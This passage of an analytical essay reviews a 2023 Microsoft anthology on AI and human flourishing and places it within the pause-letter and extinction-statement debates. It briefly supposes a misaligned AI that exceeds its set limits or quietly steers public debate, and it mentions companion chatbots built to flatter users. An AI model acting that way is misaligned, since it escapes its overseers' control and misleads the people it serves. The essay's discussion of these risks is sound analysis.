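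Farahany is less willing to rely on people adapting by themselves. She defines cognitive liberty as a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. It includes the freedom to use technologies that change the brain and protection from unwanted interference with mental privacy and freedom of thought. She builds on the English philosophers John Stuart Mill, who thought liberty necessary for moral progress, and John Locke, who held that people own and govern themselves. She thinks earlier theorists overlooked cognitive liberty because they took it for granted that people control their own minds.

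She asks for legal recognition of rights against mental manipulation, systems that detect factual distortions, and more openness about machine-generated content and its effects on thinking. She borrows the late philosopher John Arras's approach of combining continuing research and assessment with safeguards to deal with risks that nobody has yet identified.

Teachers, campaigners and chatbots all change people's beliefs, so a right against manipulation has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Farahany doesn't make that distinction. Hidden advertising may be the easiest place to start, because a regulator can check whether a company was paid to promote something and whether it told the user. Cuéllar gives limits on hidden advertising as an example of a targeted rule.

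The two parts of cognitive liberty can also conflict when people freely choose a product that then shapes their thinking. Lyubomirsky, for example, imagines an AI "life coach", available at all hours, that would suggest gratitude exercises, rehearse difficult conversations and explain why the user had just started an argument. To do this well, it might read the user's messages, diary, sleep records and hormone levels. Using it fully would mean giving up much of the mental privacy that Farahany wants to protect. Lyubomirsky herself wonders whether she could ever trust a coach whose advice might be a cover for product placement. She also asks whether AI will promote or harm connection between people, which she believes, after nearly 35 years of research, is the secret of happiness.

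She expects AI to divide people into three roughly equal groups. One will thrive, another will see both good and bad effects, and the last will "languish and even crash". She thinks the last group will probably be people without the money or psychological resources to benefit from AI. She says such splits are common in other areas, but offers no data for the equal thirds. She wants researchers to start working out which kinds of people will fall into each group, so that someone can help them in time. This suggestion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

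Lyubomirsky later helped to test part of her coaching idea. Schöne, Salecha and colleagues, in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, a working paper she co-wrote, report an experiment with 2,922 people. They preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They built four chatbots, each of which led the user through an exercise from earlier psychological research:

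- One asked people to revisit a happy experience in detail.
- Another helped them express gratitude to a particular friend or relative.
- The third asked what gave their lives meaning.
- The last helped them retell their life story as a "hero's journey", with challenges, strengths and next steps.

All four improved mood, sense of meaning and life satisfaction, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood, compared with a control chatbot. People who started with high anxiety or depression benefited too. Participants also became more interested in seeing a human therapist, including some who had previously been unwilling. In a separate national survey of 3,056 people, half of American adults expressed interest in using chatbots that researchers had tested in this way.

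Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the benefit probably came from the exercises and not from the novelty of chatting with a machine. The design doesn't show whether a printed worksheet would have worked as well. The results count only slightly against Lyubomirsky's forecast that people with few psychological resources will do badly, because the experiment measured short-term effects of structured conversations and her forecast was about everything AI might do to people's lives. Schöne and colleagues warn that their findings don't apply to all emotional support from AI.

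Companion apps differ in having no exercise to complete and no natural end. Pennebaker asked whether a future version of GPT could become a valued friend. He thought it didn't matter whether the friendship was real, since many users would experience it as one. He doubted that it would damage their other friendships, because a new human friend usually doesn't, and he expected lonely and isolated people to gain the most. However, he considered the 2023 models nowhere near acceptable for this purpose. He wanted developers to test such a friend exhaustively and to plan for users who reveal that they are suicidal or intend to kill someone.

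The AI companion Replika, which Pennebaker discusses, has 25 million users, and Microsoft's Xiaoice has 660 million, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. It cites a study in which 63 percent of the American college students who responded said that AI companions had made them less lonely or anxious. This fits Pennebaker's hopes, but it relies on the students' own judgement of what had helped them. *AI and Mental Health Care* also notes that developers design these companions to be endlessly agreeable. Pennebaker's idea of a friend includes giving helpful feedback, which a companion that always agrees can't do. Insel had the same problem with ChatGPT when it flattered him about his diary.

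Pageler is also concerned about human contact in *Medical technology and the human touch*. She has watched electronic records leave doctors with less time for patients and more work at their keyboards, and hopes language models will give some of that time back by taking over paperwork. She also hopes that a tool doctors can talk to will encourage them to think critically, whereas Wachter worries that they will come to rely on it and lose their skills.

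### Public debate

Perlmutter wants to use AI's persuasive ability for the public good. A language model can word a proposal so that different audiences understand and accept it. He recognises that extremists could use this to win recruits, but a mediator could use it to help opposing groups reach a compromise. He suspects that social media became so divisive because platforms tuned their algorithms to keep people on the site so they would click on more advertisements, and outrage was good at keeping them there. Developers already tune language models to human responses, and he wants them to tune for goodwill and constructive engagement.

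The most hopeful route he describes needs no government action, because organisations that used AI to think together would do so well that others would have to copy them. His own account of social media, where competition rewarded anger, is a reason to doubt this.

Perlmutter also considers the European Union's Digital Services Act, which asks online platforms to assess and reduce their harmful effects on elections and civic discussion. In 2023 it was not yet clear how auditors would measure these effects. He suggests simple indices that track whether polarisation is rising or falling, and whether people on different sides share an understanding of the issue. He thinks identifying such measures might be enough to make the big platforms train their AI differently.

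A platform could improve its polarisation score without improving the debate, for example by showing people less about the dispute or by leading them all to the same mistake. Perlmutter warns of the second possibility, an apparent harmony built on "some distorted consensus around a misunderstanding of reality". His safeguard is to have a representative group of citizens oversee both the experiments and the indices. Citizens are well placed to judge whether a measure is fair to their side, but they are less likely to notice an error that everyone believes, because they may believe it too. So their audit would also need to check people's beliefs against facts established independently of the platform.

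Farahany's concern about manipulation points to another weakness in mediation. If an AI explains the same proposal differently to each side, both may accept it while understanding it differently. Asking everyone to approve a single final text would reduce that risk, though what the AI told people earlier could still affect how they read it. Perlmutter responds to doubts about the whole idea by arguing that platforms already run social experiments on the public, so people can choose only how to set the terms and judge the results.

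### Catastrophe and loss of control

Most of these proposals would do little to prevent a catastrophe or stop an AI system that had escaped human control. None of the four essays in the healthcare group discusses such dangers, and neither do Insel's, McNutt's or Pennebaker's. The brief asked about benefits, so this doesn't show that the contributors thought the risks were small. Lyubomirsky ends by calling on people to "prevent calamity", but doesn't say what kind.

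In Hadfield's image of the mountain ridge, the winds that could make people fall are geopolitics, economics and inequality, and she doesn't mention AI systems with aims of their own. She argues that easier hotel bookings and better workout plans wouldn't justify the risk, but a better life for the world's poorest people could. That would set a demanding standard for AI companies, though she doesn't estimate the size of the risk or how much benefit would outweigh it.

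Gallimore illustrates the risk of losing control of AI with HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns against its crew. His advice on avoiding a similar outcome comes from GPT-4, which recommended a balance between embracing AI's potential and protecting humanity. He insists that engineers "must" play a crucial role in educating the public about AI's risks, where GPT-4 wrote that they "may". A better-informed public might press for safer systems, but neither he nor GPT-4 explains how engineers would keep control of an AI system.

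Cuéllar lists registries of model characteristics among the rules worth considering, and says they could help prevent catastrophic risks. He doesn't say what developers would have to record or who would keep the registry. A government could use one to find out which powerful models exist, but it would also need the authority to act on what it learned. He expects even targeted rules to be difficult within a single country, and harder in a divided world whose members are competing to advance AI. But he argues that fast progress doesn't rule out norms and standards. He concludes from the history of cars and fertilisers that societies should take safety and indirect effects seriously from the start.

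He also foresaw people using AI as an agent that could hire staff, write code or trade currencies for them. He thought the limits would depend less on what such systems could do than on what people would let them do. This view puts the responsibility on the people who hand over the decisions. It also assumes that a system will stay within the limits they set, which a misaligned system might not do.

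Perlmutter explicitly raises misalignment as a near-term concern. He leaves the subject for another time, but says it will demand even better collective thinking than other problems. However, the tools he proposes for improving that thinking are themselves AI systems. A misaligned mediator could influence the debate about what to do with misaligned AI. An index of polarisation wouldn't reveal the problem, because participants might still be getting on very well.

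## Where did the anthology stand in the AI debates of 2023?

While the contributors were writing about clinics and classrooms, others were publicly debating whether companies should keep building systems like GPT-4. The debate began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

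### The pause letter and its critics

The institute mainly complained that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent experts auditing compliance. It also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

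The open letter did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop other AI research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute suggested judging a system's power by the computation used to train it, and conceded that new rules would take longer than six months. The institute thought that the laboratories might welcome a pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a joint commitment would relieve this pressure.

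The sharpest reply came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had argued in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, and that ever larger models would absorb the prejudices in their training text. The institute listed the paper as evidence that AI poses "profound risks", but the four researchers did not want it used that way.

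They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and corporations who deploy it. (DAIR is the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google.) They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but complaining of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

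The institute answered that people can work on present and future harms together. Several of its proposals, such as liability and auditing, would apply to products already on sale. The two groups still disagreed about where the danger comes from. The institute feared that developers would lose control of their systems, while Gebru and her co-authors thought the companies already had too much control and that talk of superhuman machines made their products sound more capable than they were.

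The reply also bears on the anthology, although it appeared two months earlier. The institute had promised "a flourishing future with AI" once developers made it safe. In the passages that Axbom (2023) quotes, Gebru and her co-authors treat that promise as a distraction, as much a fantasy as the apocalypse. Horvitz had chosen flourishing as his theme, so they would probably have objected to his question, whatever the answers. Among the contributors, Acemoglu comes closest to their view, since he too thinks the industry builds the wrong things and keeps too much of the power.

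### The companies and the early testers

People with early access to GPT-4 were mostly enthusiastic. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board, wrote the book *Impromptu* with the model's help and published it in March. In an essay that became the John Templeton Foundation's *Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI*, he describes the book as a "travelog" of hundreds of prompts, with GPT-4's output including discussions of its own drawbacks, science fiction plots and attempts at jokes. The format is close to that of the anthology, in which eminent people spend time with the model and report back.

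Microsoft's executives opposed the pause but not regulation. Its president, Brad Smith, told an audience in Washington in April that governments should move faster on law and policy, according to Semafor. He wanted people to decide what to achieve in six months instead of stopping for that long.

Horvitz made a similar argument in an interview with *Fortune* at the end of April. As Business Insider quotes it, he respected the people who had signed and thought their concern reasonable, but he called the pause "a very ill-defined request in some ways" and doubted that it was feasible. He would prefer "more knowledge, and even an acceleration of research and development". The objection about definition was fair, and Mitchell made it too, though the institute's proposed threshold, based on computing power, partly addresses it. His preference for acceleration is more open to question, because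 it combines research that explains how models work with development that makes them stronger.

### The dispute over "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Horvitz had already supplied evidence to both sides. On the same date that appears on the pause letter, he and thirteen Microsoft colleagues released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of about 150 pages on an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Many readers took the paper as a celebration of GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute used it to argue for halting work on the model's successors, citing it as support for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

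Researchers normally test a model on standard sets of questions, but a model trained on much of the internet may have already seen those questions and their answers. Horvitz's team couldn't check whether GPT-4 had, because OpenAI kept the training data secret even from them, so they invented unusual tasks for the paper. In the best known, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from written commands. The result was crude but recognisable. They then deleted the commands for the horn, scrambled parts of the code, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, which suggested that it could work out which lines of code represented which part of the body.

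Critics replied that an outsider could not tell how new these tasks were. People have posted many TikZ drawings online, including drawings of animals. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody could properly test the paper's central claim without knowing what the model had been trained on. Outsiders also could not repeat the experiments exactly, because the team had used a version of the model that OpenAI never released to the public and had not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that big companies were using the research paper format for public relations.

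Horvitz and his colleagues had already conceded part of this, calling their approach "somewhat subjective and informal". They also reported the model's failures, including slips in arithmetic and an inability to plan ahead when writing. The test with the missing horn is better evidence than a single drawing, since simple copying would not easily explain it. But a few dozen striking examples, chosen by the people who ran the tests, can't show how often a model succeeds. AI has since advanced so far that the paper's broad expectation looks sound, but other scientists still can't check its evidence.

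The dispute matters for the anthology because Horvitz drew the three case studies for the contributors from the same months of private testing. The contributors' own sessions with the model were shorter and less systematic than his.

### The coincidence of 30 May

Horvitz's introduction to the anthology appeared on Microsoft's corporate blog on 30 May 2023. On the same day the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz is listed as a signatory.

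The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about much else to sign, and it did not require them to do anything differently. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) points out that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director Dan Hendrycks also named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks, perhaps to avoid repeating the quarrel of March.

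The Cryptonomist, a website that mainly covers cryptocurrency, pointed out that Horvitz had published an essay "in favor of AI" and signed a paper "against" it on the same day. It concluded that he was trying to be at the forefront of AI, "both good and bad". The article isn't very reliable, since it lists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent sceptics about extinction risk, among the signatories. But the suspicion is natural, because an executive who warns of disaster while promoting the product seems to be protecting his reputation whether AI turns out well or badly.

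The two documents don't contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at five percent can expect AI to turn out well and still rank it among the greatest dangers people have ever faced. The extinction statement doesn't oppose building AI, and even the pause letter, which called on companies to stop for a time, ended by looking forward to a long "AI summer". Horvitz's remarks fit this reading. In April he had called people's concern reasonable while rejecting the proposed pause, and in his introduction he wrote that realising the benefits would require technical and policy protection against malicious uses and unintended consequences.

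Firstpost reported that Horvitz told *Fortune* the idea of AI taking over was far-fetched. This is weak evidence of what he thought, because Firstpost paraphrased him and also claimed that he "lambasted" people whom he had said he respected. Even if the report is right, a far-fetched event can deserve a global effort when everyone's life is at stake.

A stronger criticism is that Horvitz did not mention extinction in his introduction or invite the contributors to discuss it in either of the two questions he gave them. If he believed that the risk belonged beside nuclear war, he could have asked twenty distinguished people to help him think about it. He may have judged that a project about flourishing was the wrong place for it, or that geophysicists and paediatricians had little to add, but he gave neither reason in the introduction.

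### Which contributors signed the letters?

At least three of the twenty essayists, Hadfield, Cuéllar and Pennebaker, signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's page listed them among several hundred others in October 2024. The page doesn't date their signatures, so they may have signed before or after their essays appeared in May and June 2023. The list is fairly trustworthy because the Center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

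It is harder to check which contributors signed the pause letter. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of about 1,340 early names, includes only one contributor, Hadfield. The institute later counted more than 31,000 signatures, so others could have signed after the list was copied. It also admitted that people had maliciously entered false names after the letter leaked early. Hadfield's signature has some independent support. *Leaders at U of T ask developers to hit the brakes* (2023), in the University of Toronto's student newspaper, The Varsity, reports that she signed two open letters on AI. At the time she was advising OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from a pause.

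Pennebaker's signature is the most revealing, because his essay on AI friendship never mentions catastrophe. The essays therefore understate how worried at least some of their authors were.

### Steering without stopping

In the pause letter, the institute asked "should we" automate all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and develop minds that might replace us. Horvitz asked in the anthology "how might" the technology help people and society guide it. Both wanted society to steer AI, but the institute thought this might require stopping development first, whereas Horvitz assumed companies would continue it.

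McNutt's model for AI in science was the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The institute, on the other side of the debate, also cited Asilomar but stressed that scientists had halted some of their experiments before they met. That precedent supports a pause better than it supports guidelines alone, because the biologists wrote the rules while the riskiest work was paused.

There was also common ground on practical policy. The institute, its critics and Farahany all wanted people to be able to recognise machine-made content, and Horvitz lists work on a standard for recording where digital media come from. Cuéllar's registries of powerful models resemble the tracking the institute asked for. A government could have adopted these measures without deciding whether extinction was a serious possibility.

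### A small audience

The anthology attracted little attention, mainly in short trade notices. McKay recommended the essays and listed the first four, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft begins "AI Anthology" blog series with post on "human flourishing"* (2023) summarised Horvitz's introduction. Both appeared at the launch, when only four of the twenty essays were available. Individual essays received more attention, and years later people were still quoting Tao's forecast about 2026.

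The open letters reached far more people than the anthology. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the extinction statement had more than 350 signatories on its first day. The Future of Life Institute said that UNESCO had used the pause letter to urge governments to act faster on AI ethics, though this is the institute's own account of its influence, and no major laboratory paused. But the letters were easy to cover, because a reporter could quote one demand, name a famous signatory and find an opponent. The anthology was harder to cover because its twenty essays made different arguments and were released over a month by a company that sold the technology.

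### Later work

The clearest sequel is in science policy, where some of the same people kept working together. In May 2024 Horvitz, McNutt, Perlmutter and 21 co-authors published "Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI", an editorial in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked researchers to disclose their use of AI, verify its output, document AI-generated data, attend to ethics and fairness, and keep monitoring AI's effects with the public involved. They also proposed a standing council to update the guidance.

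The first three principles address McNutt's 2023 concern that models left no trail of evidence and could not defend their claims. The editorial makes human scientists responsible for providing that trail and defending the claims. Its weakness is that it relies on researchers to report their own conduct, and careless or dishonest ones can leave the disclosure out.

The University of Pennsylvania Press then published a volume from the same project. The contents list shown with its chapter *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines* includes the editorial and an essay on historical precedents for managing AI. Horvitz wrote the volume's account of AI's scientific progress with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. There is no sign that the anthology led directly to either publication, and Horvitz already knew Perlmutter from the President's science council. The anthology and the two publications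 share people and an approach, which was to bring together experts from many fields to guide the use of AI.

Horvitz returned to the 2023 debates more directly in "Now, Later, and Lasting", a list of ten priorities for AI research and policy that he published in 2024 with Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone. They regretted the growing divide between people who worry about present harms and those who worry about distant ones, and argued that both kinds of harm need work. Horvitz had rejected the pause, but Stone and Conitzer appear on the blog's list of people who signed the pause letter. Conitzer and McIlraith signed the extinction statement.

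Horvitz asked about malicious uses of AI in his introduction, and he has since studied a concrete case. In October 2025, he and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could disguise the genes for dangerous toxins. Some of the disguised genes got past the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. The team worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing, but a small share of the disguised genes still escaped detection.

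His view of regulation has also become clearer. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he told a meeting of AI researchers that forbidding regulation would hold the field back, and that good rules and reliability controls help it advance faster. The *Financial Times* had reported that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying for the ban, so he was publicly disagreeing with his employer on this point.

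More recently, Horvitz has turned to what happens when AI systems help to build their successors, the theme of a podcast interview available on Audioboom by May 2026. In it he also discusses the need to protect human judgement and agency. His website lists an article in *Science* called "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI". In 2023 he had preferred gaining more knowledge to a pause, and the title suggests that he now thinks the time to do so is running short.
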